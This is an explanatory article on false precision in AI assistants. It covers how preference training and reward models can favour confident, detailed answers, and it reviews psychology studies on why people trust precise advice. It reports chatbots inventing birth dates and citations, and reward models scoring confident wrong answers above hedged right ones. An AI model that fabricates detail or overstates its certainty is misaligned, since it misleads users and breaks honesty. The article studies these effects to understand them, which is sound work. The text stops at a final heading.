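# User demand for specific answers and false precision in AI assistants

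## What false precision is and how assistants are trained

False precision means stating something more finely, or within a narrower range, than the evidence supports. Scientists and engineers have long had conventions against it, such as giving only as many digits as a measurement justifies. It has become a practical problem for AI assistants because users often want an exact date, a figure or a single cause even when the evidence doesn't support one, and an assistant can nearly always produce one. Developers also train assistants partly on people's judgments of which answer is better. If people favour a detailed, confident answer over a vaguer one with better support, training can make assistants more likely to give that kind of answer. Weather forecasters also faced public demand for a single definite forecast, and their move to forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes is the nearest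 thing to a precedent.

### Specificity, accuracy, confidence and calibration

Specificity, which some papers call granularity, is how finely an answer narrows the possibilities. A day is more specific than a year. Accuracy is whether the answer is true. The two vary separately, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) pointed out in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* using Barack Obama's birth date. "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both true, but the first tells the asker much more. "Earth" is a true answer to where anyone was born, but it is so unspecific that giving it takes no knowledge of the person.

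Confidence is how likely a speaker thinks an answer is to be true. Researchers often estimate the confidence of a language model, the kind of program that underlies an assistant, by asking it the same question many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ, and researchers treat close agreement among them as high confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) strictly distinguishes confidence from truth, because a model can reproduce a false association from its training text with perfect consistency.

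Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times in 100. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. Someone can be perfectly calibrated and still unhelpful, for example by answering every question about birthplaces with "Earth, 100 per cent certain".

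An assistant in doubt can add a hedge, a word such as "probably" that signals doubt and leaves the claim itself unchanged. It can give a coarser answer, such as a decade in place of a date. Or it can abstain and reply "I don't know". Hedging is the easiest and tells the reader least. Ellinger and Groh's illustration is "probably March 10, 1879" as an answer about Albert Einstein's birth. The word "probably" could apply to the day, the month or the year. (Einstein's birthday was in fact 14 March, so only the day is wrong, but nothing in the sentence points there.)

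### Four forms of false precision

The most familiar form of false precision is a detail more specific than the evidence supports. In December 2023 Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when a man named Mark Bils was born. The replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. The year was correct. The model evidently had some information about the year and none about the day, yet each reply gave a full date.

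Ranges can also be too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave language models estimation puzzles from school science competitions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about ten trillion), and asked for ranges that would contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99 per cent of the time did so about 65 per cent of the time, a share known as coverage. Asking for a higher probability barely changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 63 per cent when asked for 90 per cent and 64 per cent when asked for 99. Widening every range would fix coverage but reduce sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are. The main tests used small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact shortfall may not apply to current ones.

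Sometimes an answer gives a single figure when the evidence supports only a range. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, for example, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17 to an 89 per cent chance, with an average of 42. An assistant that answered "'possible' means a 42 per cent chance" would be quoting a real average but misinforming the user, since the main finding is that people do not agree on what the word means.

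The remaining form of false precision is invented supporting detail. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher and date. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged in 7.5 per cent of its responses and never declined to answer. Assistants have changed a good deal since then. Still, a false citation does more damage than a false date, because readers take it as evidence for the claim it accompanies.

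### Why an exact number can be honest

Exact numbers are not suspect in themselves. An assistant that puts the chance that a letter is a forgery at 37 per cent is expressing fairly strong doubt, and the estimate is honest if 37 in every 100 claims made at that level turn out true. The same figure is false precision in "the fire destroyed 37 per cent of the library" if nobody ever counted the books.

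Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers use multiples of five as approximations and that listeners understand them that way. A number like 52 sounds like a measurement, so "37 per cent" may suggest a firmer basis than the speaker has. A figure that precise is also hard to check. It takes roughly a thousand forecasts of 37 per cent to distinguish a forecaster whose 37 per cent forecasts come true 37 per cent of the time from one whose come true 40 per cent of the time. Where no record of that length exists, saying "between a third and two fifths" loses almost no information, but replacing the probability with a flat yes or no would be much worse.

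### A birth date as an example

Suppose a user asks a model for the birth date of a minor engraver, known only from a few prints and one parish register entry that may refer to someone else. The model's best guess is 14 March 1743, and its chances of being right at each level of detail are as follows.

| Answer | Level | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| The eighteenth century | century | 98 per cent |
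| The 1740s | decade | 90 per cent |
| 1743 | year | 55 per cent |
| 14 March 1743 | day | 10 per cent |

The engraver and the numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The chance of being right can only fall as the answer gets more specific, since the right day has to lie in the right year, but it need not fall evenly. If the decade is right, the year is also right about 61 per cent of the time (55 divided by 90), whereas the day is right only 18 per cent of the time if the year is. A blind guess at the day would be right once in 365 tries, so there is some evidence for 14 March, but not nearly enough to state the date without qualification, since it would be wrong nine times in ten.

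The vague answer "the eighteenth century" is nearly certain to be right, while the specific answer "14 March 1743" has only a 10 per cent chance. An assistant could give either without false precision if it attached the right probability. "Probably 14 March 1743" overstates the chance, because 10 per cent is not probable. "I don't know" leaves out the decade, which the model would get right nine times in ten.

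### From raw text to an assistant

Which of those answers the user gets depends heavily on training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, named Bush and stopped after one more sentence, which gave the exact first and last days of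 his presidency. Those unrequested dates are correct, and easy to get right for someone so famous, but the same habit would produce false precision if applied to the engraver.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers word by word, just as in pretraining. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models. This stage teaches the model what form an answer should take. If the examples answer questions about dates with full dates, the model can wrongly learn to give a full date even when the pretraining text didn't include the day.

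Developers then gather preference data, records of which of two answers to the same question a person (or a model standing in for one) judged better. Some labellers mark their choice on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a record of which answer won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that such records may hide how strong the preference was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users in shaping the model's behaviour. Lambert stresses that the winning answer is only the better of those on offer, and that sometimes all of them are wrong. A labeller who sees "14 March 1743" beside "the 1740s" may be unable to check either.

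### How comparisons become a score

A reward model turns these comparisons into a general scoring device. It is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output one number for a question and answer together. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

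The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B), an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

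The formula can also be used to estimate the gap between two scores from labellers' choices. If labellers choose the detailed answer over the coarser one in 60 per cent of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. That gap combines everything the labellers responded to, whether truth, clarity, tone or detail. The score doesn't separately record whether the evidence supports the detail.

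Reinforcement learning puts the scores to work. The model generates answers to a fresh set of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want and hard optimisation exploits its errors. Lambert derives what the ideal result of this trade-off would be:

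new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives the detailed and the coarser answer equally often, then with the gap of 0.41 and β at 1, the trained model gives the detailed one 60 per cent of the time, the same share as the labellers chose. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and the detailed answer appears about 98 per cent of the time. Real training does not match this ideal exactly, but a mild preference among most labellers can still lead the model to give the detailed answer almost every time, even if no labeller felt strongly about it. Measurements are needed to establish whether reward models do score detailed answers this much higher.

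In practice, training is messier than this sequence. OpenAI describes the same order for ChatGPT (a pretrained base, fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning) but says the reward signals come from a variety of sources. Developers also repeat the cycle with new comparisons and reward models. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, though it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

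### Rewards for taste and rewards for correct answers

Since late 2024, a growing share of this training has used rewards from programs, which can check the answers to some tasks. In Lambert's example, the task is to add up all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs tests. No program can check an explanation of opportunity cost in this way, so a reward model has to score it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of such training, contrasts taste, learned against a "learned judge" (the reward model), with judgment, learned against a program. Developers commonly use both kinds of reward on the same assistant.

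A checkable reward removes one route to false precision, since a confident tone earns nothing if the answer fails the check, but it can add another. A reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than an admission of ignorance. Checking also requires a reference answer, which exists for a well-documented birth date but not for the engraver's or for the single cause of a war. On questions like these, the only available reward comes from somebody's judgment of which answer is better.

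## Why people ask for specific answers and trust them

People judge an assistant's answers using habits they formed by taking advice from other people. Psychologists had studied those habits for decades before chatbots existed, mostly by having students compare estimates or advisers. They found that people strongly prefer specific and confident answers, but that this preference weakens or reverses under some conditions.

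### Narrow and wrong against wide and right

In one experiment, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They also learned the correct number, 159, which only the wider range contained. Ninety per cent still judged the narrower range better. That range was nine countries short, but it gave a fair idea of the organisation's size. From this and similar comparisons, Yaniv and Foster (1995) argued in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people trade accuracy against informativeness, which depends on how narrow an estimate is.

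How bad an error seems also depends on how precise the speaker claimed to be. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgment, Graininess and Categories*, imagine two men who both reach a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to come at "5:00 pm" and Bill at "fivish", so John seems later. Their formula therefore divides the error by the width of the range. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, set it out as follows:

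L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range, g its width and ln the natural logarithm. A lower L means an estimate that people like better. The first term penalises error and the second penalises width, with α setting how much width counts. Yaniv and Foster's value for α was 0.74, which gives these scores for three estimates of the UN's membership:

| Range | Error divided by width | Penalty for width | L |
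|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 3.10 |
| 50 to 300 | 0.06 | 4.09 | 4.15 |
| 130 to 132 | 14.00 | 0.51 | 14.51 |

The formula's result matches the judgment of the 90 per cent, and would for any α above roughly 0.4. Narrower ranges do not always score better, since "130 to 132" scores far worse than the uselessly wide range.

L favours ranges that miss the truth. For an error of a given size, L is lowest, and so best, when the width is the error divided by α, or about 1.35 times the error. Such a range reaches only two thirds of the way from its midpoint to the truth. Speakers don't know their errors in advance, but if those errors follow a bell curve and speakers choose the width with the best average score, their ranges will contain the truth only about 41 per cent of the time.

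When people estimate a number as a range, the range often misses the truth. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to groups of 43 or 44 people. One group could answer at whatever level of detail felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked, and its ranges contained the truth 55 per cent of the time (46 per cent without the answers that marked the whole scale). Another group had to give ranges they were 95 per cent sure of, and these contained the truth 43 per cent of the time. The typical member of that group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95 per cent of the time. A guess of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become minus 280 million to 740 million. Students who were shown ranges widened in this way in class called them worthless.

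People often prefer specific answers even when this can cost them money. Yaniv and Foster cite experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who described a student and asked people to guess the student's field. People often guessed a narrow category such as physics, although the natural sciences, which include physics, had to be at least as likely. In one of the experiments, the broader guess also had the higher expected payoff. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave more specific answers than they were confident in, particularly when they knew little, although they could choose any level of detail. Offering "don't know" as a response let them avoid giving such answers.

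The 1995 formula was partly guesswork, and Isengildina and Mattos object that its form was chosen subjectively. They asked 39 students what they would pay for various forecasts of a share price. The students said they would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the eventual price, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width. A range being correct was worth about as much to them as making it $1.70 narrower. The sample was small and the payments were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people value a correct range for its own sake, which the original formula leaves out.

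Researchers also disagree about why speakers give such narrow ranges. Yaniv and Foster think speakers are trying to be useful to a listener. Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016), in *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, point out that changing the listener's purpose in experiments had not changed how overprecise people were. In their own study of 49 people, those who more strongly disliked leaving questions open, a trait called need for closure, gave narrower ranges. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, defend narrow guesses as a reasonable compromise between being right and being informative. One reader replied that people are still irrational if they understand what a 90 per cent range is, are paid to get it right, and give something else. The reply seems correct when someone explicitly requests a 90 per cent range, but the defence is stronger for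 most questions to an assistant, which include no such request.

### Why vague answers sound ignorant

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why listeners expect detail. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he proposed that conversation rests on shared expectations, which he called maxims. Speakers are expected to be as informative as the exchange requires (the maxim of quantity) and not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence (the maxim of quality). These maxims can conflict. In Grice's example, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller obviously needs a more specific answer, and so concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town.

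A less specific answer therefore implies that the speaker doesn't know a more specific one. If an assistant dates the engraver's birth to "the 1740s", the user may infer that the assistant is badly informed and that a better one would know the day, though perhaps nobody does.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider an estimate more precise and have more confidence in it when it is given in finer units, even if the quantity is the same. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that the choice of unit stops influencing people once they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, honesty or willingness to cooperate.

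When a person gives a specific answer, it is often reasonable to infer that they know the subject well. In Yaniv and Foster's 1997 studies, the width of a range predicted the size of the error, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of that correlation must come from the questions, since both errors and ranges are larger for populations than for dates. Still, someone who volunteers an exact day has usually seen it written down. Users who trust an assistant's specific answers are making the same inference, but it can fail there. ChatGPT gave three birthdays for Mark Bils, and the extra detail was no evidence of extra knowledge.

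### Precise numbers and confident advisers

Precision makes a speaker seem more confident, and Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this with numbers in 2014. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two of their experiments. In the first, volunteers read answers to geography questions, some given to two decimal places (20.85 miles) and some to the nearest whole number (21 miles). They judged the people who gave the more precise answers to be more confident. In the second, volunteers played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, some round ($60) and some not ($63). They preferred advice from the people who gave unrounded figures, before anyone had established that those figures were right.

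Stated confidence has a similar effect. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students assess two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. An early announcement of the research (Wake Forest University, 2001) reported that the advisers judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one. The adviser's confidence also led students to think the adviser had made more correct calls. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more.

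Advisers claim more confidence when it wins them customers. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore set up a small market in which volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each round, the guessers could buy advice from one of several other volunteers. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers claimed more and more confidence over the rounds. Guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence had a stronger effect on their choices. The escalation disappeared without competition, when guessers could only take or leave one person's advice.

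*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, a set of experiments on pairs of people who had to agree on an answer, showed that the confidence heuristic worked in much the same way through computer messages as face to face. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a firm voice or a steady gaze. Whoever suggested an answer first was also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak. People with strong evidence usually went first, so going first was a fair signal of it in these pairs.

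### When people accept doubt

Most of these experiments compare a confident adviser with a less confident one, so they do not show what people dislike about the less confident adviser. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons investigated this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), with eleven studies and 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a ball game, and then rated it or chose between advisers. As in earlier work, they thought less of advisers who said that they were "not sure". But they did not give lower ratings to advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

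An adviser can express doubt about a fact without sounding doubtful of their own competence. "There is a 90 per cent chance that he was born in the 1740s" states the uncertainty confidently, while "I'm not sure, maybe the 1740s" gives much the same information but sounds apologetic. If Gaertig and Simmons's result carries over to assistants, an assistant that states its uncertainty confidently will lose less trust than one that sounds unsure of itself.

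How much precision people want also depends on the subject. The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed a congruence principle, under which an estimate should be as precise as the nature of the uncertainty allows. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a paper on climate projections, illustrates it with two examples. People expect an exact figure for the chance that an American man will live at least a given number of years, but probably not for the chance of a "substantial drop" in unemployment "in the foreseeable future". According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, a speaker who gives a single figure for something that can't be calculated loses credibility, whereas a range can preserve it.

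One large experiment on a health-risk calculator fits this pattern. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, about 3,400 people received estimates of their risk with different numbers of decimal places. They rated whole numbers the most believable, but only slightly, at 4.35 on a six-point scale compared with 4.24 for one decimal place. This seems to contradict the finding about 20.85 miles. The results may differ because anyone can measure a distance to a hundredth of a mile, but few people believe that a website can measure their chance of falling ill that precisely.

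Listeners also differ in how they judge confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Data pooled from many judges could hide a minority like this.

### Whether the listener can check

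In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested whether people trust a confident adviser less after learning that the adviser was wrong. The 184 participants, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise the estimate. Some advisers were highly confident, averaging 95 per cent certainty that the weight lay in a particular ten-pound band, and others averaged 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. The researchers made each adviser either right all five times or wrong by two to four bands all five times.

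Confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave confident, inaccurate ones low credibility ratings. In the second experiment, the researchers withheld feedback on accuracy or charged for it, and confident advisers influenced participants whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the adviser's record. Misplaced confidence can therefore go unnoticed, because it makes people less likely to check.

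Access to feedback largely explains why these results differ from Price and Stone's, but the facts have to be easy to check as well as available. Sah and colleagues suspected that Price and Stone's students had a harder time judging calibration than people in earlier experiments on eyewitnesses, where a single exposed error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility. Comparing two dozen probabilities with the outcomes of two dozen stocks takes effort. Radzevick and Moore's guessers had feedback and used it, but not enough to stop the confident advisers from winning.

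Whether listeners can check an answer seems to determine how long a speaker benefits from misplaced confidence, but it explains less about why listeners prefer narrow estimates or which expressions of doubt they resent. The people who preferred "140 to 150" did so even though they already knew the answer was 159. A near miss seems forgivable if the estimate was useful, and the range came with no claim to be 95 per cent certain. Gaertig and Simmons's participants accepted ranges and probabilities without first having been misled by false certainty.

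This matters for assistants because some of their answers are much easier to check than others. A user who is told that a shop closes at six will soon find out if it closes at five, but may never have reason to check the engraver's birthday. Yaniv and Foster observed that speakers get credit for being informative as soon as they speak, but for being accurate only once the facts are known. When the evidence cannot settle a question, the accuracy of the answer may never be judged.

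### Trust in chatbot answers

Experiments with chatbots show similar habits, though most of them vary the length or support of an answer rather than its specificity. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations that models write by default. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, which suggests that users take doubt into account when the text expresses it.

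In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both what people thought of such answers and what they did with them. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the responses were wrong, and each included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people ended up agreeing with Theta.

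| Theta's answer | Bare answer | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 per cent | 78 per cent | 73 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Wrong | 78 per cent | 83 per cent | 68 per cent | 77 per cent |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether its answer was right or wrong. For answers without sources, they rated the quality of its justification at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up: 71 per cent wanted to after a bare correct answer, but only 28 per cent after a correct answer with an explanation. As with Sah and colleagues' confident advisers, people were less inclined to probe the more satisfying answer.

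Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the assistant's answer was wrong, those who clicked reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, though this may be because careful people click more. People also often missed errors they could have caught without clicking. For example, Theta wrongly said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When explanations contradicted themselves like this, people still agreed with the answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when explanations were consistent.

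*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) used comparisons closer to those that developers collect for training. It studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Crowd workers saw pairs of answers, one built from relevant documents and one that covered a single aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. They said they trusted the better-sourced answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. Adding truthful notes about each answer, such as a list of its sources or a statement that it had none, raised the figure to 165, just over half.

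Workers who preferred the weaker answer often commented that it was clearer or easier to act on. Specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not they were factual. This is the most direct evidence here that invented detail can win trust, but it comes from free-text comments, not a measured comparison. The headline figures also have limits. Choosing an answer from the model's memory before seeing any sources was not necessarily a mistake, since such an answer can be true. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

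### Paid participants and actual users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid participants or students answering questions someone else had chosen. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people can't answer. Real users sometimes know a lot about what they ask, and they can look elsewhere when the answer matters to them. They may also care less about a passing question than a participant would with a prize at stake. These differences could make real users more or less susceptible to false precision, and the experiments don't show which.

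Surveys of chatbot users help only a little. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google every day and 60 used only Google daily. Asked whether they would prefer ChatGPT for its ease of use "despite incorrect or misleading information", daily users of both averaged 3.54 on a five-point scale of agreement, and the others averaged 2.38. So regular ChatGPT users say they would put up with some error for convenience. But they too were paid to answer, and agreeing with a statement about errors in general is very different from accepting a particular wrong date. The survey also doesn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more tolerant of errors or tolerant people use it more.

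None of these chatbot studies tested whether people prefer an exact date or a well-supported decade for the same event. Nor did any follow users long enough to see how often they discover an invented detail, or whether they trust the assistant less afterwards. Oppenheimer, in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, mentions legal research suggesting that people grow sceptical of someone who was confidently wrong, but adds that nobody had tested this with investment advice. Developers are better placed to find out because they have records of what users ask and how they react. But the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI uses in training can miss errors that users discover later. A user can click seconds after reading "14 March 1743" and has little reason to change the rating if a parish register proves the date wrong a year later.

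## How reward models score detail and doubt

A labeller comparing two answers can only penalise the errors they notice before choosing. How often labellers check details therefore strongly affects whether an invented one raises or lowers an answer's score.

### When an invented detail pays

Suppose an assistant can add a detail to an answer, such as the day and month of a birth. The detail is right with probability p, and a labeller checks it with probability v. A wrong detail comes to light only if the labeller checks it, so the chance of exposure is v(1 − p). An exposed error costs the answer l points. Otherwise the detail gains it g points, either because it is right or because nobody noticed that it was wrong. On average, adding the detail changes the score by

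g × (1 − v(1 − p)) − l × v(1 − p)

which is above zero as long as

v(1 − p) < g / (g + l)

The engraver's birthday, "14 March 1743", had a 10 per cent chance of being right. If an exposed error loses four times as much as an unexposed detail gains (g = 1, l = 4), the right-hand side is 0.2. Dividing that by 0.9, the chance that the date is wrong, gives about 0.22, so adding the day raises the expected score as long as labellers check fewer than about 22 per cent of details.

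At this end of the scale, the assistant's evidence hardly matters, since even a random day would raise the expected score until labellers checked 20 per cent of details. Giving only the year, which has a 55 per cent chance of being right, would raise it up to a checking rate of 44 per cent. Giving the decade would raise it even if labellers checked everything, because the 10 per cent risk of error is below 0.2. Heavier penalties can't easily make up for rare checking. If labellers check 2 per cent of details, the penalty for an exposed error has to be about 55 times the gain before the invented day stops raising the expected score.

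The formula makes two doubtful assumptions: that labellers check confident and hesitant answers equally often, and that detail raises the score when they find no error.

### What labellers miss and what they mark down

Evidence that people favour assertive answers goes back to the first years of chatbots. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five language models to answer requests either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample.

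| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 57 per cent |
| None | 4.3 per cent | 20.3 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2 per cent | 24.6 per cent | 9 per cent |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors and drew the fewest complaints. The last column is a rough stand-in for v, and by that measure only the cautious answers were checked enough that inventing the engraver's birthday would lose on average. The ratios count whole answers, not single details, and depend on the researchers' own verdicts being correct. They may also overstate how well the crowdworkers caught errors, since some of their complaints could have been false alarms.

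These crowdworkers were also told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group had no such instructions and gave the answers an overall mark by whatever criteria they liked, which is much closer to what labellers do when they produce preference data. In a first round of the study, a refusal to answer lowered this overall mark far more than a factual error did. So an exposed error may lower a score less than it does in the formula's example, while "I don't know" lowers it a lot.

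To see how labellers treat expressions of doubt, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public sets of preference data for phrases of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected answers and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected answers, at 2.95 against 2.72 per cent. Labellers slightly favoured plain statements over either kind of phrase, and hedged answers did worst.

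However, a plain statement already sounds certain. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that began with a claim of certainty.

The same researchers tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained on these data. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7 per cent chance that a judge prefers the plain one, although the human preference in the data was slight. The comparison is loose, because the data cover all sorts of requests and hedges are rarely useful in answers about capital cities. Still,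 it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a mild human preference.

### Confident wrong answers and hedged right ones

Later studies varied only the confidence an answer expressed and measured the effect on the score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models made up of about 3,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. They drew the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

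When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence line, the reward model ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher 97 per cent of the time if the answer was the better one of its pair. Rewarding confidence in a good answer is reasonable, but ArmoRM also scored the confident copy higher 87 per cent of the time if the answer was the worse one. Without confidence lines, ArmoRM ranked the better answer first in 92 per cent of pairs. That fell to 41 per cent when the better answer had a low confidence number and the worse one had a high number. Tulu 2, a model trained by direct preference optimization, had a much weaker bias, scoring the confident copy of the worse answer higher 59 per cent of the time.

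In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models, including the one then at the top of the main public ranking, score confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. They used questions with known answers, from school maths to university subjects, and compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". By their standard, a good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

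The reward models broke this order in two ways. They generally scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. The top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged version higher in only 2.4 per cent of cases on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They also often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. Hedging the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 27.1 points for Skywork-Llama-8B. On school maths questions, that model scored the hedged right answer above a wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time.

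It made little difference whether the reward model could identify the right answer itself. On the MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got wrong, where a hedge would have been most appropriate, it still scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one 98.6 per cent of the time. The model seems to penalise hedging language however strong or weak the evidence is.

These tests covered only some ways of expressing doubt. Apologetic phrases like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also make people respect human advisers less. None of the reward-model studies here tested a sentence like "there is a 90 per cent chance that he was born in the 1740s".

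### Why vague answers sometimes score higher

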